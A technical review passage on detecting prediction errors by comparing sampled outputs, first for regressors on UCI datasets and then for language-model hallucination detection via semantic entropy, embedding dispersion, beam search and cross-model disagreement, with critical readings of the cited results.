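If the regressor's errors shrink by the same proportion everywhere, the ranking of inputs may stay the same. The damage is greater if they shrink more at some inputs than at others. Suppose the regressor has memorised the training examples in a noisy region. DV-D's estimator will learn that errors there are small, and step 3 will label those examples good. The labels will agree with the estimate because both come from the same misleading errors. The learned h will then give low scores to new inputs in that region, even though the regressor is often wrong there.

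This problem affects DV-Y less because its estimator learns from the true values rather than the regressor's errors, although its good and bad labels still have the problem. Altieri and colleagues found that methods based on the distribution of Y tended to do better than those based on the errors. They suggest that the regressor's role in training may explain the difference.

Reusing the training examples can also leave too few bad ones. On the naval dataset, 0.9% of test predictions were bad at the highest tolerance for the absolute error. At that rate, the roughly 10,700 training examples would include fewer than 100 bad ones, and smaller training errors would reduce the number further. A regressor that fitted every training example to within ε would leave no bad examples to learn from.

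A separate tuning set avoids these problems if there is enough data. With less data, a builder can split the training set into five parts, train a regressor on four, record its errors on the fifth, and repeat this for each part. Every example then has an error from a regressor that didn't train on it. The errors come from five slightly different regressors instead of the final one, but that is usually a smaller distortion.

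### Results on eight datasets

Altieri and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), a common source of regression test problems. For each of ten random seeds, they trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The test examples were not used in training, so the results reflect any harm from reusing the training data.

The table shows the results for the absolute error at the lowest of three tolerances. Tolerances are in standard deviations of the true values. AUROCs are percentages, averaged over the ten seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

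| Dataset | Tolerance | Bad inputs | Best baseline | Best learned h | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naval | 0.175 | 2.6% | 93.9 ± 3.8 | 96.7 ± 1.3 | 2.8 |
| power | 0.3 | 14.1% | 70.4 ± 2.6 | 71.5 ± 2.5 | 1.1 |
| kin8nm | 0.6 | 4.2% | 78.6 ± 2.7 | 78.6 ± 2.7 | 0.0 |
| wine | 0.1 | 87.4% | 94.5 ± 2.5 | 95.2 ± 2.1 | 0.7 |
| concrete | 0.2 | 36.7% | 73.1 ± 3.8 | 74.4 ± 3.4 | 1.3 |
| energy | 0.025 | 61.2% | 72.5 ± 6.8 | 75.1 ± 6.0 | 2.6 |
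| boston | 0.25 | 31.8% | 72.8 ± 7.2 | 73.7 ± 7.7 | 0.9 |
| yacht | 0.025 | 62.6% | 92.4 ± 4.4 | 94.3 ± 3.3 | 1.9 |

Three tolerances and two error measures on eight datasets make 48 such comparisons. The best learned h had a higher AUROC in 39, tied in three and had a lower AUROC in six. The average gain was about one percentage point. The largest gain was 3.7 points, on boston with the relative error, and the largest loss 2.2 points, on wine with the relative error. On yacht, the learned functions raised AUROC with the absolute error and lowered it with the relative error at all three tolerances.

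Every gain in the table is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across seeds, so someone who trains one detector on one split could easily see a difference in the other direction. The averages are more certain. If the ten runs were independent, averaging them would divide the standard deviation by about 3.2, making the gain on naval about twice its uncertainty and the gain on power about equal to it. But the runs reuse the same data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Each seed gives both detectors the same test examples, so the differences within each seed would be a more sensitive test, but Altieri and colleagues report only the separate averages and standard deviations.

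The small gains are mostly in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. This evidence is weaker than 39 wins out of 48 might suggest, because the three tolerances and two error measures for each dataset use the same examples.

The comparison also uses the best estimator for each side, chosen after the test results are known, whereas a builder has to choose one beforehand. On the naval dataset, at the lowest tolerance for the absolute error, the baselines ranged from 56.9% to 93.9%, so a poor choice of estimator could hurt performance far more than learning h is likely to improve it.

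The improvement on naval looks larger when measured in false alarms. To catch 90% of the bad predictions, the best baseline had to flag 20% of the good ones, while DV-D with SQR had to flag 11%. Of 10,000 predictions, about 260 would be bad and either detector would catch 234 of them, but DV-D with SQR would reduce the false alarms from about 1,950 to 1,070. On power, the best baseline had to flag 69% of the good predictions and DV-D with SQR had to flag 68%.

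A simpler correction, based on conformal prediction, matched the learned h on both of these datasets. Conformal prediction adjusts a model's prediction intervals so that they contain the true value at a chosen rate, averaged over all inputs. Altieri and colleagues calculated the rate that the corrected method would assign to the interval within ε of the prediction, and used 1 minus that rate as the estimate of P_B. This estimate has no guarantee for individual inputs, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average.

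With this correction, the SQR baseline for errors reached 96.5% on naval and 71.5% on power, compared with 96.7% and 71.5% for DV-D. So the headline gains on these two datasets don't require a learned comparison function. But the correction was unreliable elsewhere, raising the AUROC in only 52% of 144 experiments. On kin8nm, with a tolerance of 0.8, it left the failed SQR baseline at 49.8% and lowered the CG baseline for errors from 83.1% to 60.3%.

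Altieri and colleagues released their source code in May 2024, so a builder can run the plain baseline, the conformal correction and the learned h on the same held-out data before choosing between them.

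## Comparing sampled answers from a language model

When the outputs are answers from a language model, h has to compare what they mean. A regressor's errors are numbers, which a small network can compare directly, but these answers are text. Checking whether two answers are identical would count every change of wording as a disagreement. Counting shared words can miss a real disagreement. For example, "He was born on 3 July" and "He was born on 5 July" differ in only one word, but at most one of them can be true.

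### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false answers in a *Nature* paper in 2024. The method sorts sampled answers into semantic clusters, each holding answers with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the procedure:

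1. Sample N answers to the question.
2. Take the answers in turn. Compare each one with the first answer in every existing cluster, using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails another.
3. If the two answers entail each other in the context of the question, put the new answer in that cluster. If it matches no cluster, start a new one.
4. Work out the share pₖ of answers in each cluster and compute the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

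Entailment has to hold in both directions because "He was born on 3 July" entails "He was born in July", but the second does not entail the first.

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Li, Dai and Li use logarithms to base 2, which turns the same result into 1.30 bits, so a threshold copied from another paper may be in the wrong unit.

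Of the 45 pairs of answers, 27 (6×3 + 6×1 + 3×1) contain answers from different clusters. This share, 0.6, estimates Rao's diversity coefficient, with h equal to 1 for answers in different clusters and 0 otherwise. Semantic entropy is not an average over pairs, and the two measures can rank questions differently, just as Shannon entropy and the Gini index can.

This version counts the sampled answers in each cluster. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, note that the original instead added up the probabilities the model gave those answers, which produces a biased estimate. Counting also works when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

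The clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the NLI model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, C forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. If B comes first, all three share a cluster and the entropy is zero.

Sampled answers can also differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Park and Cho use the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. A well-informed model could name a different valid method each time. Park and Cho suggest making the question more specific.

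### Graded measures of difference

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision for each comparison, while graded measures keep the degree of similarity. In the table, s(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The embedding of answer i (a vector of numbers that represents its meaning), scaled to length 1, is uᵢ, and the average embedding is ū.

| Score | Formula | An average of h over pairs? |
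|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | no |
| Mean pairwise dissimilarity | 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ [1 − s(aᵢ, aⱼ)], over i < j | yes, h = 1 − s |
| Dissimilarity to the reported answer y* | (1/N) · Σ [1 − s(aᵢ, y*)] | no |
| EigenScore, trace version | (1/N) · Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖² | yes, h = 1 − cosine |
| Kernel Language Entropy | −Σ λₖ log λₖ | no |
| Radial Dispersion Score | Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖₁ | no |

Mean pairwise dissimilarity is the simplest form of Rao's coefficient, provided that the similarity measure s is symmetric. An NLI model's entailment probability is not symmetric, so Park and Cho average the probabilities for the two directions.

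*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses the dissimilarity between the samples and the answer the user sees. This score depends on which answer the model reports, which fixes a weakness of diversity coefficients. Suppose ten samples form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, and the similarity s is 1 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. The score is then 0.4 if the reported answer y* is in the cluster of 6 and 0.9 if it is in the cluster of 1. If y* were itself a random draw, the average score would be Rao's coefficient.

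EigenScore appears to measure distance from a centre, but for embeddings of length 1 it reduces to a comparison of pairs:

(1/N) Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖² = 1 − ‖ū‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − uᵢ·uⱼ),

where uᵢ·uⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The sum includes each answer's comparison with itself, so the correction factor N/(N − 1) from earlier applies. The formula is the one that Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, give for EigenScore, as a cheap substitute for the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the embeddings. That entropy depends on the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, which is not an average over pairs. A builder who uses existing code should check which of the two it computes.

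Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a matrix of similarities between all the answers, scales it so that its eigenvalues λₖ add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those eigenvalues. If similarities are 1 within clusters and 0 across them, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares and the result is ordinary semantic entropy, 0.90 in the example. The two measures differ when answers are partly alike. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, whereas clustering would give either 0 or 0.69. Replacing the entropy with 1 − Σλₖ² gives a diversity coefficient with h = 1 − s².

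Nguyen and colleagues' Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) adds up the distances from each embedding to the centre. It measures each distance as the sum of absolute differences over all coordinates, which removes the link between distances to the centre and distances between pairs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that EigenScore reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the embeddings sum to zero, however they are arranged, while RDS can still distinguish such cases. But some of that sensitivity comes from the choice of axes. Ten embeddings split between two opposite directions have an RDS of 10 if the directions lie along an axis and 14.1 if they are rotated by 45 degrees in two dimensions, although the rotation doesn't make any answer more different from the others. RDS is also a total, so it grows with the number of answers, N, unless divided by N.

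Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores on four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, two of science questions and two of arithmetic. Averaged over the 16 model-dataset combinations, AUROC was 0.789 for RDS, 0.797 for a version of RDS weighted by the model's probabilities, 0.776 for EigenScore computed from a small external sentence encoder, and 0.697 for semantic entropy. On the 12 combinations where the model's internal states were available, EigenScore averaged 0.636 with those states and 0.782 with the external encoder. The choice of embedding therefore affected AUROC far more than the choice between RDS and a plain diversity coefficient.

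### Choosing how to draw

As with a classifier, raising a language model's temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. The detector then measures disagreement in the rescaled distribution instead of the model's own, so scores at different temperatures aren't comparable. Top-p sampling also changes the distribution, by excluding the least likely words. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for false answers, uses a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Li, Dai and Li sample at a temperature of 0.8 and use a separate temperature of 0.05 to generate the answer they check, so that the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

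No single temperature suits every task. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature for a detector that combines several signals. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461, which is worse than chance. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706.

Most of these experiments use five or ten samples. Pawar and colleagues tested up to 20 and found that ten gave the highest average AUROC, though the best number varied by dataset. For one model on the science dataset GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues found that EigenScore on external embeddings reached 0.604 with five answers, 0.662 with ten and 0.643 with twenty. They attribute the drop after ten to noise from unlikely answers. This explanation is doubtful if the draws are independent, because adding draws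 brings the estimate closer to its true value. GPQA's test set has only about 200 questions, so chance could explain a drop of 0.02.

Drawing ten samples requires ten generations in addition to the reported answer. Clustering them by entailment takes from 9 comparisons if all the answers agree to 45 if they all differ, and each comparison requires two runs of the NLI model. Embedding-based scores need only ten runs of the encoder, plus arithmetic that takes almost no compute. Li, Fang and colleagues found that detectors which sample repeatedly consistently took more total time than those using a single answer.

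#### Beam search

Short answers often repeat. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. When answers were two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), 30–50% of them duplicated an earlier one. When answers were longer than eight tokens, about 17% did. Fadeeva and colleagues regard the duplicates as wasted computation, but discarding them would also discard the evidence that answers agree. If ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, for example, keeping only one answer from each cluster would make every pair disagree.

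Their alternative is beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel and returns M different complete ones. These answers are neither random nor independent, so they need weights that reflect the model's probabilities:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ), and score = Σ wᵢ [1 − s(bᵢ, y*)],

where bᵢ is the i-th answer from the beam search. Suppose the search returns answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, the model reports the first, and every other possible answer means something different. The true dissimilarity is 0.4. The weighted score is 0.29, because the search missed 15% of the probability, and equal weights would give 0.67. Three random draws would be right on average, but with a typical error of 0.28, compared with the weighted score's 0.11.

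Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has the smaller error whenever its M answers cover more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is 84% for ten answers. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met this condition, but because the proof covers the worst case, beam search can also have the smaller error on questions that don't meet it.

One evaluation of six models on six question-answering datasets used the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if a detector rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects the worst answers first. With dissimilarity to the reported answer as the detector, beam search raised the ratio from 0.505 to 0.543 on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 on that of Qwen 3 8B. For one model, the advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens. Beam search also needs the model's probabilities, which some providers withhold.

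#### Steered sampling

Park and Cho still sample answers at random but steer each new one away from the meanings already found. At each step, they lower the log-probability of a candidate word by λ times the similarity between the unfinished answer and the most similar earlier one. Off-the-shelf natural language inference (NLI) models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho fine-tuned 0.3% of one such model's parameters on truncated text.

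Each answer now depends on the ones before it, and rare meanings appear too often. To correct for this, Park and Cho weight each answer by p/q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under steering, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. If steering made an answer ten times as likely, its weight before rescaling is one tenth. When p and q are far apart, a few answers can have most of the total weight, which makes the estimate unstable. Park and Cho reduce this instability with a control variate, a correction based on a related quantity (here, the answers' log-probabilities). Steering also requires the NLI model to score many candidate words at every step, so drawing fewer samples does not necessarily reduce computation.

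### What can be trained

REL-U and the DV methods learn h from examples of good and bad predictions. Detectors for language models have several trainable parts, but most serve a different purpose.

The NLI model in semantic entropy is a learned function of two answers, and averaging its outputs in both directions makes it symmetric, as Altieri and colleagues did with their network. It therefore has the same form as a learned h, but it was trained to predict whether one sentence entails another, not whether a language model's answer was right.

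Semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned the models themselves to vary their answers more. In the first method, the model learns from several wordings of each correct answer. In the second, it learns to prefer a varied set of correct wordings to a repetitive one. Neither method rewards the model for changing the meaning of its answers when it is uncertain, but they hope that training it to vary its wording will also make it vary its facts where its knowledge is weak.

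The experiments used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open). The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| Fine-tuning | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.712 |
| ordinary, one wording per answer | 0.736 |
| several wordings per answer | 0.749 |
| preference for varied sets | 0.746 |
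| both methods | 0.761 |

About half of the combined method's gain would therefore have come from ordinary fine-tuning. On NQ-Open, at a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, training on several wordings reduced the share of errors that went undetected from 33.7% to 19.0%. The same training lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%, whereas accuracy with the preference method was 69.5%. In both methods, h stays fixed and training changes the distribution of the draws.

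Li, Dai and Li also report that the fine-tuned model's semantic entropy can predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could leave the deployed model unchanged and use the fine-tuned copy only to draw samples, much as a regressor relies on a second estimator.

Pawar and colleagues combine disagreement in meaning with token probabilities. Their Gated method uses an entropy score when the answers form two or more clusters. With only one cluster, it uses a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained here on token probabilities from all the answers. Their Stacked method always uses a logistic regression, which takes both kinds of signal. Its inputs include the number of clusters, a measure of semantic spread, and the averages, variances and extremes of token confidence across the answers.

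Stacked is thus an auxiliary model that takes the pattern of disagreement as input and learns from labelled errors. It has the right objective, but it scores the whole set of answers at once instead of averaging a function of two. Part of it comes close, because a variance is half the average squared difference between two draws. If a builder used only inputs that are averages over pairs, such as variances and mean dissimilarities, and kept the weights wₖ non-negative, the regression would rank questions by a diversity coefficient with

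h = Σ wₖ hₖ,

where each hₖ is a fixed comparison. That would be a learned symmetric h, with few enough weights to fit on a small tuning set. Pawar and colleagues did not test this restricted version.

Semantic entropy probes (SEP), one of the detectors in OpenHalDet, predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states while it writes a single answer. Once trained, they don't require sampling multiple answers. They are trained to predict disagreement between answers rather than error.

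### Results under a common protocol

Figures are hard to compare across papers, and sometimes even within one paper. Li, Dai and Li report an AUROC of 0.715 for semantic entropy on NQ-Open in their main experiment but 0.629 in a comparison with other methods, both using Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning. The gap is larger than most of the improvements they report.

OpenHalDet avoids much of this problem by running 16 detectors on the same generated answers. It covers 17 datasets and four main models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. All the sampling detectors use the same five draws per question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

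| Detector | What it uses | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | clusters of sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore | internal states for sampled answers | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Lexical similarity | words shared by sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | whether samples contradict the main answer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
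| Perplexity | token probabilities of one answer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Self-evaluation | the model's probability that its answer is false | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| SEP | internal states, trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SAPLMA | internal states, trained on labelled errors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

On ordinary questions, the four sampling detectors did worse than perplexity, which needs no extra answers. A builder who can see token probabilities should therefore measure perplexity first, then check whether sampling adds anything. SAPLMA did better than perplexity, but it was trained on 60% of each dataset and requires access to the model's internal states.

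In OpenHalDet's mathematics column, scores depended heavily on how the same sampled answers were compared. Semantic entropy was close to chance, while simple word overlap reached 0.74. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two long solutions rarely entail each other in full, even if they end with the same number. Extracting the final answer before comparing would probably have helped. Nguyen and colleagues, who graded arithmetic answers by exact match, found that semantic entropy averaged 0.82 on SVAMP, one of the two datasets behind the column.

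OpenHalDet's weakest results may look better than they should. Dozens of the AUROCs in its main table lie between 0.50 and 0.55, but none is below 0.50. Uninformative scores should give AUROCs both above and below 0.50, so Li, Fang and colleagues may have chosen each score's direction after seeing the labels. The labels come from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose mistakes would make the detectors harder to tell apart.

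Pawar and colleagues ran 13 methods on seven datasets with newer models, including GPT-5.4. The table gives some of the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. They clustered answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. The von Neumann score is the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, as in Kernel Language Entropy. CoCoA multiplies the reported answer's improbability by its average dissimilarity to the samples.

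| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.629 |
| financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
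| long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.435 | 0.625 |
| handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

The cheques provide the clearest evidence for a graded measure. Two readings of an amount may differ in a single digit, so their embeddings are nearly identical and clustering puts them together. Semantic entropy then misses the difference, but the von Neumann score, computed from the same similarities, reached 0.774. The graded approach had no such advantage for Llama 3 8B in the comparison by Li, Dai and Li, which used entailment for clustering. Kernel Language Entropy averaged 0.713 over three datasets, and semantic entropy averaged 0.720.

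TopK had the highest average on GPT-5.4, where its formula reduces to one term. The formula normally adds the model's uncertainty between alternative tokens to the variance across answers of their average log-probability. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the first term is zero. The remaining term is a variance, and therefore a diversity coefficient, with h equal to half the squared difference between two answers' average log-probabilities. It compares the model's confidence in each answer and does not use the answers' content.

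A Stacked method had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. The datasets are small, with between 30 and 200 labelled examples each, and on each one the leading method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of at least one competitor. Pawar and colleagues also trained and tested Stacked on the same kind of question each time, so the results give little evidence of how well it works when the tuning set comes from one task and users ask about another.

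## Draws that agree on a wrong answer, and other failures

A detector that compares draws misses an error when every draw repeats it, and raises a false alarm when the draws differ even though the output is right. Both failures occur with language models. A detector that worked in testing can also fail later if the inputs or the model change, or if someone tampers with them.

### The same wrong answer every time

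Unanimous answers are often wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) includes results for questions on which all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers had the same meaning. These results imply that about 25% of the answers were wrong on TriviaQA and about 44% on a second set of questions. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

Such errors put a ceiling on what the detector can achieve. Suppose that 40% of a model's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones are unanimous. Even if every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one, the AUROC is at most

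0.6 + ½ · 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.76,

because the unanimous answers tie with one another and the unanimous wrong ones lose to all the rest.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames this failure on preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One clustering method put all ten answers in a single cluster for 40% of the questions, and another did so for 79%. On the first method's 40%, detectors that compare samples had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are within one answer, had an AUROC of 0.603.

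The 0.500 follows from the definition, because every question in that group has the same score. The 0.603 is a real measurement, but a weak result for a detector. The shares of 40% and 79% depend heavily on how Liu decided whether two answers were the same.

| Clustering method | Questions | Share with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| shared letter pairs | 790 | 40.0% |
| embeddings | 790 | 79.0% |
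| shared letter pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| entailment, three NLI models | 200 | 6.0–9.0% |

The letter-pair method lists the pairs of neighbouring characters in two answers and merges the answers if they share at least 40% of all the pairs. "He was born on 3 July" and "He was born on 5 July" share 81%, so it would merge them. Entailment, the usual method for semantic entropy, finds far fewer questions on which all the draws agree. Liu argues that entailment wrongly separates answers that make the same point with different details. That is plausible for answers a sentence or more long, but the true share of unanimous questions remains unknown. For Mistral 7B, that share is 1% on 200 questions when measured with letter pairs, and 78% and 92% on 50 questions when measured with two embedding models.

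The letter-pair results also contain an inconsistency. The share of unanimous questions reportedly rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can split clusters but never merge them, so the share should fall.

On the 200 questions, semantic entropy with entailment had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51. More than 90% of the questions had at least two clusters, so uniform answers can't be the main reason it failed. The clusters may have reflected details that had little to do with correctness. The labels were also noisy, because they came from a small language model whose labels matched TruthfulQA's answer templates only 77% of the time.

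The evidence about training is stronger because Liu used the same clustering method to compare versions of the same model. The table shows the share of the 200 questions that had a single letter-pair cluster.

| Model family | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | no public version | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Zephyr version | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
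| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Unanimous answers became more common in all three families, but the change was large only in Qwen3. Qwen3's figure of 28.5% also depends on short answers. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens cut the figure from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts have fewer letter pairs in common even when they agree. The 28.5% is therefore a poor guide to other models, and nobody appears to have replicated the study independently.

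Other work supports parts of the account. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) also starts from the observation that aligned models often lack diversity, and studies how their probabilities concentrate on few continuations. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy with entailment reached 0.58 on TruthfulQA. The entropy averaged 0.115 on wrong answers and 0.060 on right ones, so the wrong answers were only slightly more varied. The paper's explanation is that models absorb common misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently.

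*Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models* reports that total entropy fell after alignment, but the link between entropy per token and variety of meaning became almost three times as strong. The variation that remains after preference training may therefore be more informative, although the study measured diversity rather than error.

### Looking inside a single answer

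When samples agree, the model's token probabilities may still indicate that the answer is unreliable. *Semantic Energy* computes a score from the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into those probabilities. For questions on which all the samples agreed, the score's AUROC was 62.1% on TriviaQA and 66.7% on the second set.

Token entropy can also fail where sampling works. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that Qwen 0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of zero. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C. The entropy across these answers was 1.92 bits, which was above the threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered "B".

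The two measurements can't describe the same distribution. That paper reports that such answers typically have a probability above 0.999. If "D" did, five draws would all be "D" at least 99.5% of the time. The samples presumably came from different settings. A builder comparing the two scores should first check that they use the same prompt and temperature.

Raising the temperature is another option, but it may not be enough. In Liu's test with five samples per question, all five fell into a single cluster for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5.

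Liu advises against relying on sampling if all the draws fall into a single cluster on more than 5% of questions. That rule is too crude, because draws from a model that is usually right should agree on most questions. The error rate among unanimous answers matters more, and a builder can measure it on the tuning set.

### Comparing the answers with those of other models

A second model may give a different answer to a question that the first always gets wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. Let r and r′ be two answers from the model under test, q an answer from another model, and s the similarity of two answers. Then

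within = E[1 − s(r, r′)],

across = E[1 − s(r, q)], averaged over the other models, and

gap = across − within.

The first quantity is Rao's coefficient with h = 1 − s. Hamidieh and colleagues treat the gap as an estimate of model ignorance and add it to the first quantity. The sum is

within + gap = across,

so the final score is simply the average difference between the tested model's answers and those of the comparison models.

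Suppose a model always answers "3 July", and of four other models, one always agrees and three always give other dates. If s is 1 for matching dates and 0 otherwise, the within-model disagreement is 0 and the score is 0.75. If all four also say "3 July", the score is 0. The score can also be negative. If a model gives one date 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two of its draws differ 48% of the time, but its draws differ from those of a model that always gives the first date only 40% of the time.

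Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using 100 prompts per task. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, including the model under test, so both methods used ten samples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Task | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.582 | 0.733 |
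| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| XSum, summaries | 0.603 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open, web search questions | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 0.716 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| QASPER, questions on scientific papers | 0.610 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The paper's figures for the tenth task, translation, conflict. The results for individual models average 0.742 and 0.867, but a later table gives 0.315 and 0.384.

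The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large ones because each model made about 30 to 40 errors there. On CoQA the models were right on 93 to 97 of the 100 prompts, so each AUROC depends on three to seven wrong answers.

The improvement also appears where repeated draws are worst at detecting errors. Among the 5% of answers with the least within-model disagreement, wrong answers had a significantly larger gap than right ones. The AUROC also rose for larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

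Drawing more samples from one model worked less well than drawing from several models. On TriviaQA, twenty samples from a single model gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, while one sample from each of five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B with two samples per model is 0.87 in this test but 0.776 in the main results.

Comparison models can also make the detector worse. The AUROC fell in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, five of which involved Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, at 69%, while two of the others were right less than 40% of the time. The AUROC for Llama's arithmetic answers fell from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because many of the disagreements came from the other models' mistakes.

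The method needs several models but no access to their internal states. Running five models in turn on one graphics processor took 392 seconds, while drawing ten samples from a single model took 244 seconds. With a processor for each, the five models took about 78 seconds.

### When several models share the error

The method depends on models making different mistakes. On TruthfulQA the gain was only 0.024, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions may also contribute, since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

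*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On a benchmark with three wrong options per question, random choice would produce a match a third of the time. Models matched substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Pairs shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Choosing better comparison models therefore doesn't automatically make their errors more independent.

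On a benchmark of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one model nearly always disagreed with a wrong answer. But if only one of the other 14 models disagrees, the average difference is 0.07, which a detector would treat as strong agreement.

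Comparing two models misses more errors when their wrong answers tend to match. Suppose a second model is also wrong on half of the first model's confident errors. If it chose at random among three wrong options in those cases, the comparison would miss about 17% of the first model's confident errors. If its wrong answers matched the first model's 87% of the time, the comparison would miss about 44%.

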